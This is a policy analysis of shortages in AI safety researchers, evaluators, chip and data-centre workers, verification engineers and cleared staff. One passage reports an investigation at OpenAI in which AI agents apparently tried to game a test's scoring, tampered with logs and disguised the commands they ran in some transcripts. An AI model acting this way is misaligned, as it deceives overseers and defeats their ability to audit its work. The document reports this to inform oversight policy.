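MATS Research concluded from its interviews that the main shortage is senior people who can supervise others. Each can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so even organisations with funding turn promising beginners away. These organisations prefer people who can set their own research agenda and need little help. Even if each of the 600 technical specialists counted in 2025 supervised two newcomers, at least 800 of the expected fellows would have no supervisor.

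The interviews are fairly few, and MATS chose the organisations itself. But the finding is more believable because a training programme has little to gain from reporting that beginners are plentiful. The hiring records also weakly support it, since safety was among the few areas in which OpenAI's job advertisements had stayed open longest.

Employers may be causing part of the shortage by hiring too cautiously. One safety organisation received 670 applications for a single post. An experienced applicant elsewhere went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Organisations this cautious will probably lose some people from other fields who could have become good supervisors after a few months of learning about AI.

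Evaluators are scarce for a different reason, at least in the US government, which struggles to match private-sector pay. In a job advertisement for its testing team, CAISI justifies using a special hiring power by citing its parent agency's "severe shortage of candidates" for such posts. Applicants need at least a year of relevant technical experience, which a degree can't replace. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told lawmakers that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. IFP's plan allows about $351,000 a year for each employee, including overheads. Anthropic spent almost that much per employee in a single quarter of 2026, though most of it was stock.

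METR does the same kind of work and has found it easier to hire. It reports strong interest from candidates and has recently hired researchers from top doctoral programmes. The shortage of evaluators therefore seems to be much worse inside the US government than outside it. Training more graduates would do little to fix this unless the government also offered better pay or more attractive jobs.

More fellowship places for beginners would be a poor use of public money at the moment. A government could instead pay experienced researchers to spend part of their time supervising, and fund one- or two-year posts under them. Some employers told MATS that three months is too short to tell whether someone can do research independently or only does well under close supervision. Others would prefer four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates. Shorter trials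 would help employers choose among existing candidates, but probably wouldn't produce more supervisors.

### Will AI do the safety research too?

If AI takes over safety research, a government could spend years training people for work that no longer exists. In August 2026, AI agents doing alignment research already found better ways to fix model faults than researchers had proposed, and the employers MATS interviewed expect to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

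But those were known faults in small models, with benchmarks to measure them. There was no benchmark for what happened at OpenAI in July, so the investigators first had to find out what the agents were trying to do. AI helped only partly. Their automated classifier was especially bad at telling whether agents were trying to trick the test's scoring system or tamper with the logs.

The agents had also altered some of the evidence by disguising the commands they were really running in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. An AI reviewer that took the transcripts at face value could miss this. The investigators also made mistakes, such as thinking "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Going back to OpenAI to ask more questions therefore helped in a way that faster analysis alone would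 not have.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. METR rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how much it tried to hide this. If an agent deletes logs while freeing up disk space, whether it was tidying up or destroying evidence depends on what it had reason to know and what its user would have allowed. AI can collect the facts, but a company that lets its own model decide which incidents count as failures has a clear conflict of interest.

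Someone has to answer for a company's decision to release a model. A model can recommend a release, but it can't be fired or taken to court if the release goes badly. This is a good reason to keep well-informed people in charge, though it doesn't require many of them. Those who approve releases also need an independent way to judge a model's advice, especially since models did poorly at judging safety proposals in the TASTE test.

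Automation will probably change the mix of specialists before it removes the need for them. MATS found that senior engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly, while juniors often accept the result. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expect people who can start entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experiments. These are predictions, and MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report proved.

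IFP expects that CAISI could hire many engineers early to build its tests, then move them to other work and keep running the tests for years. This seems optimistic, because a test that is difficult today could be useless in a year if the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every few months. People who can design new tests will remain in demand for longer than IFP's plan implies, unless AI learns to design tests reliably.

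### Employing specialists or funding them outside

A government can employ these specialists itself or pay other organisations to do so. Its own staff can advise ministers directly and, once vetted, work with secret information. AISI has gained influence this way. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to AISI. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. AISI's larger staff could explain the difference, but so could other factors, such as limits on what CAISI was allowed to make public.

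CAISI's recent history shows the main risk of relying on government staff, which a bigger budget would not remove. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Three months later, his successor announced that he was leaving. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

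Outside organisations have more freedom over hiring and publication, but they depend on companies for access. Although METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its investigators considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A legal right of access and public funding would make it easier for investigators to be blunt.

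Alignment research is the easiest part of the work for governments to fund externally, because much of it needs neither secret information nor official authority. AISI funds outside researchers as well as employing its own, and says its Alignment Project announced funding for 60 projects in February 2026. IFP wants CAISI to organise a group of outside evaluators and to help pay for the computing that companies' alignment teams use. Subsidising computing is riskier, since a company might accept the subsidy and cut its own spending.

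FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a middle course, in which the Commerce Department would sponsor a laboratory outside the civil service to work for the government over the long term. The laboratory could be more flexible than CAISI, but it would compete with CAISI for the same few senior people. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the government also plans a reserve of vetted outside experts to call on in emergencies. The reserve would suit incident investigation, because that work comes in bursts.

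A government should probably employ the people who test unreleased models, lead investigations and advise on releases, while funding most alignment research outside government. It should also pay for some outside evaluators, who could still speak if a minister silenced the official ones. Many of the best candidates for the official posts will have worked at a frontier AI company. Kratsios wants to bring such people in for limited tours of duty, but few will come if they can lose the job within a week because of a previous employer. CAISI already requires staff to disclose their finances, which is a more sensible way to deal with conflicts of interest.

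## Engineers and tradespeople for chips, data centres and electricity

An AI agent could suggest a hundred variations on the easy-problems-first experiment in an afternoon. If each one needed 300 chips for a week, a company would need 30,000 chips to run them all in the same week. Someone has to make those chips, put up a building for them and connect it to a power supply. AI has made this work cheaper to plan but not much cheaper to do. If bottlenecks shift as research labour gets cheaper, physical work is an obvious candidate for the next one.

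By Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, doubling computing power speeds up research by about 37%, even if researchers work no faster. Worldwide investment in data centres reached $565 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, though much of this capacity serves customers rather than research.

### What holds up a new data centre

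The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises countries on energy, published its latest projection in November 2026. It projects that, under governments' stated policies, data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency says growth is limited by slow grid connections and by shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment. It expects the shortages to last for years and moderated its projection because of them.

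Packaging means joining a processor closely to its memory so data can move quickly between them. Power equipment includes transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and gas turbines, which some developers install on site because they can't get a grid connection soon enough. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the newsletter writer currentclimatedp, puts the wait at one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. Manufacturers are cautious about adding capacity, presumably because demand could fall before a new factory pays for itself.

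Grid connections can take even longer. Transmission projects may take three to five times as long to build as a large data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting in connection queues. That is about 20 times the capacity of all the world's data centres, although the queues also include renewable power and storage projects.

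Local opposition adds to the delays. In the first quarter of 2026, it blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects worth about $130 billion, according to figures from the research project Data Center Watch, cited by the University of Florida. New York has since adopted a moratorium on new data centres. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* found that developers had delayed or cancelled half of the 12 gigawatts of American capacity planned for 2026.

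A shortage of workers isn't among the IEA's four limits, but it may contribute to them, since around 60% of the energy companies in an earlier IEA survey reported labour shortages. Any shortage has so far been mild enough to allow rapid building. The combined capacity of 93 large AI data centres that the agency tracks with satellite images grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years.

### How many people do this work

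In chip factories, known as fabs, process engineers design and refine the steps that turn silicon into chips, while technicians install, calibrate and repair the machines. McKinsey, the chip industry group SEMI and a federally funded training network published the main American forecast for these workers in July 2026. Quinn's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* gives its figures. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, a CSET report by Karsten and Koslosky (2026), describes the current workforce and how people train for it.

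The projections for electricians come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the national headcount comes from O\*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends*. workxyz's *Electrical Engineers* reproduces the bureau's figures for electrical engineers.

| Group in the United States | Working now | Forecast | Usual training | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip engineers and scientists | roughly 90,000 | 104,000 more engineers needed by 2030 (McKinsey and SEMI) | degree of four years or more, then one to two years for those new to the industry | no figure |
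| Fab technicians and operators | roughly 110,000 | 73,000 more technicians needed by 2030 (McKinsey and SEMI) | ten days to two years | no figure |
| Electricians | 818,700 | 81,000 openings a year to 2034 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | about four years | $62,350 |
| Electrical engineers | 188,790 | 11,700 openings a year to 2034 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | four-year degree | $111,910 |

The table's two chip headcounts are approximate. About 236,000 Americans worked in chip fabrication or made its machinery in 2023. Karsten and Koslosky put engineers and scientists at 39% of the fabrication workforce, and technicians and operators at nearly half of foundry jobs. The headcounts are those shares of the 236,000.

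The bureau expects the number of electricians to grow by about 7,700 a year, so about nine in ten of the 81,000 yearly openings will come from people retiring or changing occupation. These openings don't necessarily mean there is a shortage. If a tenth fewer electricians left each year, the country would keep about 7,300 more of them a year, nearly as many as the projected growth. Retaining electricians could therefore help as much as a large training programme, and sooner.

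Power-system engineers, who plan and run electricity grids, are hard to identify in these statistics because the category "electrical engineer" also covers people who design phones. The IEA reports that 1.4 grid workers worldwide are nearing retirement for every young person who joins, compared with 1.2 across the economy. For the energy sector as a whole in advanced economies, it reports 2.4 workers nearing retirement for each one under 25.

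Data-centre cooling specialists are also difficult to count, because official categories group them with people who repair home air conditioning. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* shows why their work is getting harder. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much peak power as 65 households. Engineers have to remove as much heat from each rack as about 30 gas boilers produce, and the rack's electrical load can swing by more than half within a second. Power density rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027, so a cooling course designed in 2020 would already be out of date.

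The Atlantic Council's *Building talent and institutional readiness* adds networks and optics to the hardware skills that AI needs. Specialists in these fields connect thousands of chips so they can work on one training run. As with cooling, general job titles make it hard to tell how many people can do this at the scale of an AI data centre.

Packaging is the worst gap in the data because the IEA considers it a bottleneck. Karsten and Koslosky leave it out because they concentrate on fabs, and the forecast of 104,000 engineers combines many specialities. A government that wants to train packaging engineers would first have to ask companies how many more they need.

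### From a training place to a working data centre

Suppose a government pays for an extra electrician's apprenticeship in January 2027. The training centre needs a few months to hire an instructor and recruit an apprentice, who starts in September. A traditional apprenticeship takes four years, according to Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*, so she qualifies in September 2031. If she then spends two years wiring a new data centre, it opens in late 2033. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher more than five years earlier.

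The apprentice will be useful well before 2031 because she works while she learns. But in the early years she needs a qualified electrician to supervise her, and data centre developers are trying to hire the same electricians. As with safety fellowships, supervisors may run short before training places do.

Four years of training is also less of a handicap here than it would be in software, because power equipment may take just as long to arrive. If a developer ordered a gas turbine on the day the government paid for the apprenticeship and waited five years, the turbine would arrive in January 2032, four months after the apprentice qualified. She will be too late for the buildings that companies are putting up now, but may be in time for later ones.

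Companies have tried to speed up training. Meta offers a four-week course, while labour unions argue that the four-year route produces more well-rounded workers. The unions may be right, but a short course can still be useful because a large site has plenty of repetitive work that someone could learn in a month. Broader training will matter more when the site is finished, since a data centre needs far fewer people to run than to build. A qualified electrician could move on to houses, factories or the grid more easily than someone who had learned only one part of the job.

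Chip engineers take longer to train. A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 graduates in 2031 and, without industry experience, needs one or two more years of specialised training. Engineers from other industries can retrain without taking another degree. According to Quinn, Arizona could close its projected gap of about 5,900 chip engineers and 4,200 technicians by converting about 5% of its workers in related engineering jobs and 2% of those in related technical jobs. The aerospace, defence and car companies that employ these people would object to losing even these small shares.

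### How far to trust the chip forecasts

McKinsey and SEMI estimate that the American chip industry will need 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030 but will get about 62,000. That leaves a shortfall of 127,000, and the top of their range is 157,000. The difference between those two shortfall figures is close to the 31,000 workers they expect from programmes under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. The range therefore probably depends mostly on whether those programmes supply the expected workers.

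SEMI represents chip companies, which benefit when the public pays to train their staff, and the study recommends that government funding continue. This is a reason to check the forecast against what has happened so far, though the forecast may still be right.

Forecasts of chip employment do not have a very good record. In 2023, according to Manufacturing USA, the industry expected to grow from about 345,000 jobs to 460,000 by 2030 and feared that 67,000 of the new jobs would go unfilled. Since then, the forecast shortfall has roughly doubled while the workforce has shrunk. *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), from the staffing firm Amtec, finds that employment in chip and electronic component manufacturing fell from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400. If the 189,000 jobs are all new, the industry would have to grow by more than half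 in under five years.

A shortage of workers seems unlikely to explain the fall in technicians' employment. More than 900 people completed a ten-day course in Arizona that local colleges created with Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. A sizeable share of the graduates who answered a survey were still looking for work, because employers had slowed their hiring. Short courses can lead to jobs much more often when employers help to time them. Quinn reports placement rates of 70% to 90% for programmes that follow hiring cycles.

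That timing is hard to predict. In 2024, McKinsey's *Seeking wafer makers* forecast that demand for technicians would reach about 17,000 in 2027 and fall to nearly 10,000 by 2029. The 2026 study projects that demand will accelerate after 2027, when several fabs are due to start up at once. A college that had planned around the earlier forecast would have trained people for a 2027 peak that is now expected later.

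A shortage of engineers is more believable than a shortage of technicians. In the 2026 survey, 73% of employers had significant difficulty filling engineering jobs, compared with 48% for technician jobs. Eastland and Smillie report in *Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival* that CHIPS Act programmes have increased the supply of technicians but have hardly affected the supply of engineers. Participants in a CSET roundtable in May 2025 were also more worried about the supply of people with advanced degrees than about the supply of technicians.

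Relatively low pay explains part of the shortage. Only about 3% of American engineering graduates go into chips, and most choose better-paid work in fields such as software. If AI agents make software jobs scarcer, more graduates may go into chips without any government programme. Chip companies could also raise salaries now, although this wouldn't give new recruits the year or two of experience that the job requires.

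The quickest way for the United States to get more chip engineers is probably to keep the international students who already study there. In 2024, international students earned six in ten advanced degrees in chip-related engineering and computer science subjects. McKinsey and SEMI expect 35% to 40% of master's and doctoral graduates to leave the country. Giving a visa to someone who has just finished a doctorate can add an engineer to the workforce years sooner than creating a new undergraduate place.

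Other countries want the same people, and Canada, Britain and Singapore are simplifying their visas for chip specialists. SEMI expects that by 2030 Europe will be short of more than 100,000 engineers and the Asia-Pacific region, which includes Taiwan and China, more than 200,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*. These regional forecasts have the same weakness as the American one and don't count quite the same workers, so they can't be used to rank countries. They do suggest that recruiting abroad would mostly move the shortage from one country to another. The United States also starts from a weak position, as its share of the world's chip fabrication fell from around 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2023.

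China looks better placed in energy. The share of its young people entering energy-related courses has grown by a quarter over the past decade. Emerging economies as a group have about one energy worker nearing retirement for each one under 25, less than half the ratio in advanced economies.

### Who goes without electricians

Pay data suggest that electricians are hard to find. Employees of non-residential electrical contractors earned 6.7% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while pay at residential contractors rose 2.6%. That gap was the widest since at least 2000, according to KPMG figures in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The job site Indeed found that hourly installation and maintenance jobs at data centres paid 42% more than similar jobs elsewhere, according to *Data Center Gold Rush Sparks Big Paydays for Electricians*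 (PYMNTS, 2026).

But these figures also show that data centre developers can usually overcome the shortage by paying more. Ken Simonson, chief economist of an American contractors' association, told Osmonbekov that labour costs are minor compared with the income developers expect from opening quickly. Developers pay for overtime, travel and housing to bring in workers from other parts of the country. Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals* reports that an electrician in Abilene, Texas, near one of OpenAI's largest sites, knew of a local firm that had lost 42 workers in a day.

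In the year to November 2026, American homebuilding contractors cut 27,800 jobs, while contractors who work on data centres, factories and offices added 80,600. Even if everyone who left homebuilding had moved to the other group, they would account for only about a third of its growth. Simonson blames the slump in homebuilding mainly on high mortgage rates and house prices, so data centres are probably a smaller cause.

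A typical data centre employs about 1,600 to 1,700 people during construction, according to IRMI's *Elevated Construction and Power Generation Equipment Costs for AI Data Centers*. If the United States were building 100 at once and a third of the workers were electricians, these projects would need roughly 55,000 electricians, or 7% of the national total. This would be manageable across the country but very disruptive in a town like Abilene. However, the largest AI sites need many more workers than a typical data centre.

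Electricians are therefore not scarce for AI companies in the full sense, because the companies can attract them from other work fairly quickly with higher pay. They may still be scarce for the country, which also needs houses and a bigger grid. A government might reasonably train more of them, but it should count the training as housing and energy policy too, and not expect it to speed up AI development much.

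### What AI and a slump would change

AI threatens chip design jobs more than jobs on the factory floor. Designing a chip is mostly work on a computer, and Google has used AI for several years to help lay out its own AI chips. The machines in a chip factory drift out of adjustment and break, and although AI can help diagnose the fault, a technician usually has to fix it. The IEA found that current uses of AI in energy do little to reduce the need for people in construction, operations and maintenance. Robots may eventually change this, and some already help with pipefitting.

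A slump could reduce demand for these workers before robots do. Karsten and Koslosky warn that the current wave of building chip factories is temporary, and that the specialised workforce could disperse when it ends, leaving the next wave with the same shortage. Chip companies have made this worse by hiring quickly in good years and laying people off in bad ones, which gives students a good reason to choose another industry.

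Power-system engineers are a safer investment because countries will need larger grids even if AI spending collapses. They could also directly help with one of the IEA's four limits. The agency estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the projects now in queues. Under a flexible connection, for instance, a data centre might get power sooner if it agrees to use less when the grid is under strain. Engineers have to check whether the grid can cope with each project. A government could fund extra engineers at one grid operator and see whether its queue moved faster, which would be better evidence than another survey of employers.

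### Engineers for checking international AI agreements

A much smaller group of hardware engineers could matter because they can build technology to verify international agreements on the pace of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Countries would be reluctant to sign an agreement to pace development if they couldn't tell whether the others were keeping it. IFP reports that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on the verification technology.

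Some engineers are trying to build meters that infer from a data centre's power use what kind of work its chips are doing, without revealing the company's secrets. Others work on secure mechanisms inside the chips, or on ways to rerun a small sample of a data centre's computations and compare the results. Any party to an agreement might tamper with the equipment, so the engineers have to know how to attack hardware as well as build it. IFP proposes a contest in which teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated.

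Fifty more engineers would double the field and cost about $18 million a year, at the $351,000 a year that IFP allows for each CAISI employee. They would also need hardware to take apart, and IFP puts an ideal cluster for prototypes at tens of millions of dollars. The total is small compared with spending on AI infrastructure, and few other skills would let a government increase the world's supply so much with a single programme.

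If no government wants an agreement, much of the work would go unused, but companies could still use the same tools to show one another that they weren't training models on dangerous virology data. Waiting until governments want an agreement would be riskier, because most of the promising ideas don't yet have a working prototype. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for ways to evade the checks in a pilot data centre, so some of these engineers would probably need security clearances.

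## People cleared to handle secret AI work

An engineer who helps an intelligence agency look for ways to cheat on an AI agreement needs a security clearance, as does a scientist who tests a model against secret questions about weapons. A clearance is a government's formal decision to trust someone with secret information up to a set level, which in the United States is confidential, secret or top secret. People with a clearance can read information up to that level only if they need it for their jobs.

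### How someone gets cleared

People can apply for an American security clearance only after a federal agency, or a company that works for one, offers them a job that requires it. They normally have to be US citizens. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, allows exceptions for foreigners with special expertise, but only for particular projects and only for information that the United States could release to their home country.

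*GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program* (Collins, 2026) lists the stages that follow. *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* (Homeland Security News Wire), by a former intelligence official, describes what the early stages are like for the candidate.

1. Application: she completes a long questionnaire about her life.
2. Investigation: officials may look into her jobs, finances, travel, foreign contacts, drug use and any crimes, and interview her employers, neighbours, friends and family. The CIA adds a polygraph.
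3. Adjudication: officials weigh the findings and decide whether to clear her.
4. Continuous vetting: the government keeps checking for new problems for as long as she holds the clearance.

The latest official figures, published by the US Government Accountability Office in February 2026, show that the fastest 90% of first-time top secret clearances took an average of 206 days as of early 2025, against a goal of 114. The average excludes the slowest 10% of cases, which may well include many people with complicated foreign ties.

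Even the 206-day figure is less reliable than it looks. *The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly Wrong* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that GAO also found 63% of the official clearance statistics inaccurate or incomplete, with an error in the processing times that lasted from 2020 to 2024. A government that promised to cut the wait by a month might be unable to tell whether it had succeeded.

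An outdated computer system is part of the problem. A GAO official told a House hearing that the Pentagon had planned to finish a replacement in 2019 and now expects to finish it in 2027 or 2028, as reported in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. According to Collins, the department had spent $2.4 billion on the replacement by 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion.

Agencies can grant interim access while an investigation continues. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim top secret access for up to six months, which is shorter than the average investigation. Homeland Security News Wire cites a report that one of his aides worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process. Interim access may be unavoidable when a new administration arrives, but relying on it is risky if nobody makes sure the investigation happens.

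Britain differs most clearly in allowing foreign citizens to hold clearances. Applicants normally need several years of residence so that officials can check their past, and the intelligence agencies and some other sensitive employers require British citizenship. A foreign researcher who has lived in London for years may therefore qualify for work that her counterpart in Washington could do only under a rare exception.

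### Why automation may create more secret work

Automated research makes a model's weights more valuable to steal, as IFP argues. It may also make each insider more dangerous. A dishonest researcher who writes her own code can damage or copy her own project, but one who supervises dozens of agents may have access to much more of the company's work. If fewer people oversee more powerful systems, each one's trustworthiness matters more.

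Protecting the weights takes several kinds of staff. Security engineers limit who can copy them and watch for unusual transfers. Others simulate thefts to find weaknesses, or look for distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Most of these people can do their daily work without a clearance. But an agency that knows which foreign group is attacking a company, and how, may be able to tell only someone who is cleared. Each company therefore needs at least a few cleared engineers who can adjust its defenses in response to a secret warning.

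Governments also want to examine models before release. According to Horizon, an executive order of June 2026 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. Experts need security clearance to run or improve that benchmark. By August the agency wanted access to every AI model, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

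The armed forces also need cleared experts to install AI systems on classified networks and find out why those systems fail. In May the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help evaluate commercial models and make them more secure.

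Some of this demand comes from political choices rather than automation. As a civilian body, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts think this is unlikely to continue if security agencies gain more control over testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI and others have argued for keeping evaluation in a civilian agency. Requiring a clearance to run a test can create a shortage of testers even if the test hasn't changed, so a government should ask what has to be secret before it estimates how many more cleared people it needs.

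### How the pool narrows

Suppose an agency wants someone to judge how quickly a foreign laboratory could use a stolen model. That person first needs AI skill. The agency could look beyond the 600 or so technical safety specialists to other AI researchers, but few of those researchers will know much about both model training and security.

The other way to find this person is to search among people who already have clearances. The United States has over four million of them. If one in 6,700 had the right AI skills, they would match the whole technical safety field of 2025 in number. That many may not have the skills, and the Department of War is poorly placed to find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* cites reports that the department can't identify which of its staff are capable in AI or which posts need AI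 skills. A search of existing staff would be cheap. For less specialised work, training a cleared engineer in AI may also be quicker than getting a clearance for an AI engineer.

The citizenship rule clearly excludes many recent graduates, but the best-known numbers are a poor guide to how many. Myers (2026) cites a study of 4,622 authors at leading AI conferences which found that China educates more top AI researchers than any other country. Where someone took a first degree doesn't reliably indicate citizenship, since a Beijing graduate may have become an American and an Indian citizen may have studied only in California. International students' share of American advanced degrees, about six in ten in chip-related subjects, is somewhat better evidence because most of those students were foreign citizens at the time. However, some of them will become citizens, and the subjects are much broader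 than AI.

The candidate also has to be willing to work for the government. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, blames pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules for deterring candidates. Divestment rules, which make officials sell investments that could bias their decisions, are hard on people from AI start-ups. Someone whose savings are mostly shares in a private company may have trouble selling them, or may not want to sell just before the company goes public.

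Vetting removes more people, though there is no figure for how many AI researchers it would reject. Foreign contacts are an obvious difficulty because the field is so international. A citizen with parents in Shanghai and former classmates at Chinese AI companies has to explain much more to investigators than one who has never lived abroad, even if both are equally loyal.

Finally, the remaining candidates have to wait for clearance. At the recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would almost triple during a 206-day wait, so a job might change considerably before the person cleared for it starts. Congressman Kweisi Mfume complained at the February hearing that engineers and scientists can wait months or even years, as IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo* reports. The wait probably also drives away some of the best candidates, because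 they have the most other offers.

### The reserve that President Trump ordered

The main American response is an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The government would call on this group of outside experts when an AI problem threatens national security. Most of them could keep their ordinary jobs and salaries in the meantime, which would avoid much of the pay problem.

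The memorandum devotes one sentence to the reserve. It gives the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" it, in coordination with the Secretary of Homeland Security. It describes the members only as "non-governmental AI talent" and sets no size and no rules on citizenship, pay or conflicts of interest. Horizon calls the reserve a "vetted pool", but the memorandum doesn't specify a vetting process or whether all members will need clearances.

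The 120 days ended on 3 October. OPM could have met that deadline by holding a few planning meetings, and two months later the reserve still appears to be mostly a plan. OPM has also been working with the Pentagon on War Force, a campaign to recruit highly skilled engineers, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. War Force draws on OPM's Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for one or two years. These programmes might find good people, but the reserve is meant to provide outside experts, not full-time agency staff.

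Small Wars Journal calls the reserve "novel and untested" and expects trouble with clearance times, private pay and intellectual property. Intellectual property could be a problem because a member from OpenAI who spent a month examining a flaw in Anthropic's model would learn things useful to her employer, and Anthropic might reasonably refuse to let her in.

Siskind (2026), in *China's Sputnik moment*, asks whether Trump's reserve will succeed where the last one stalled. The history of the US Digital Service, though it wasn't a reserve, shows how quickly a scheme for borrowing outside experts can change. It began under President Obama and brought technologists into government for limited terms. On the first day of his second term, Trump turned it into the home of DOGE, his cost-cutting team. Many of the original staff quit or lost their jobs within months, and about 50 remained in December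 2025, according to Defense One (2025).

The new reserve could be just as fragile. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that it has no dedicated funding and was not created by law, so the next president could drop it. The group wants Congress to create a reserve by law, fund it, and have its members' clearances processed in advance.

That proposal is the group's own, and it wasn't in the House's draft defence bill for 2027 when the group reviewed the text in June. The draft included two hiring pilots. One would bring Tech Force into the Department of War and select people by testing their skills, and the other would speed up recruitment in important technologies, including AI. Two other sections would require the department's civilian buyers to understand AI, and under one of them buyers would have to demonstrate their ability rather than hold a certificate.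 These measures might make the department a better customer for AI systems, but they wouldn't provide cleared experts who could be sent out the day after an attack.

Clearing people in advance is the most useful part of the reserve idea. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes seven plausible AI crises in the next two to five years, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a defence system that causes an accidental escalation. It finds that government hiring takes months, while a crisis may leave only days to respond, and it too recommends a pre-cleared reserve. If vetting a biologist who knows AI takes seven months, it is far better to do it before an outbreak.

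But clearing people the government may never call leaves investigators less time for everyone else in the queue, and reserve members' knowledge can go stale while they wait. A reserve should therefore be small, and its members should practise with the agencies they would join. The Institute also suggests arranging contracts in advance that guarantee no hours but let an agency bring someone in immediately, which could help with the hiring paperwork that a clearance doesn't remove.

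The scale of planned hiring is another reason for caution. A federal AI hiring drive under President Biden recruited about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 intake, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Tech Force aims for 1,000 fellows a year. A special authority lets it hire quickly, but LawAI expects slow clearances to delay it. If a tenth of the fellows needed top secret access, those 100 people would wait a combined 56 years at the average pace, or almost seven months each.

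### The Air Force's plan

The Department of the Air Force has concentrated on recruiting and keeping AI staff. Airforce Technology describes a plan to simplify hiring for critical AI jobs, offer financial incentives and match recruits with projects that matter to defence. The department also wants to make better use of the AI experts it already employs.

The most promising part is a career path that lets technical staff earn promotion without becoming managers. AI companies already pay extra for technical judgement, so a service that promotes people only into management will probably lose many of its best specialists. The path should also cover members of the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve, some of whom may work in the technology industry. The government has often vetted military reservists already, which makes them attractive candidates for a surge force.

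For training, the plan sensibly emphasises proven skills over completed courses. But the published outline includes no measures on clearances. Getting recruits to accept jobs sooner won't make the Air Force much faster if they still wait just as long for access.

### What strict vetting costs

Strict vetting makes theft less likely, though nobody has measured how large the effect is for AI researchers. It also excludes some honest people and delays others. Whether strict vetting is worthwhile for a particular person depends on what that person could steal.

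To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose strict vetting lowers the chance that an employee helps to steal a model by one in 10,000, and the theft would do $10 billion of damage. Vetting that employee is then worth $1 million. If the employee could reach only test results whose loss would cost $100 million, the same vetting would be worth $10,000.

During the 206-day wait for vetting, the government loses about $198,000 worth of her work, based on the $351,000 a year that IFP allows for each CAISI employee. Vetting is easily worth that delay if she handles the weights, but not if she handles only the test results. If the rules exclude her altogether and nobody can replace her, the loss after three years is just over $1 million, which makes the decision close even if she would handle the weights.

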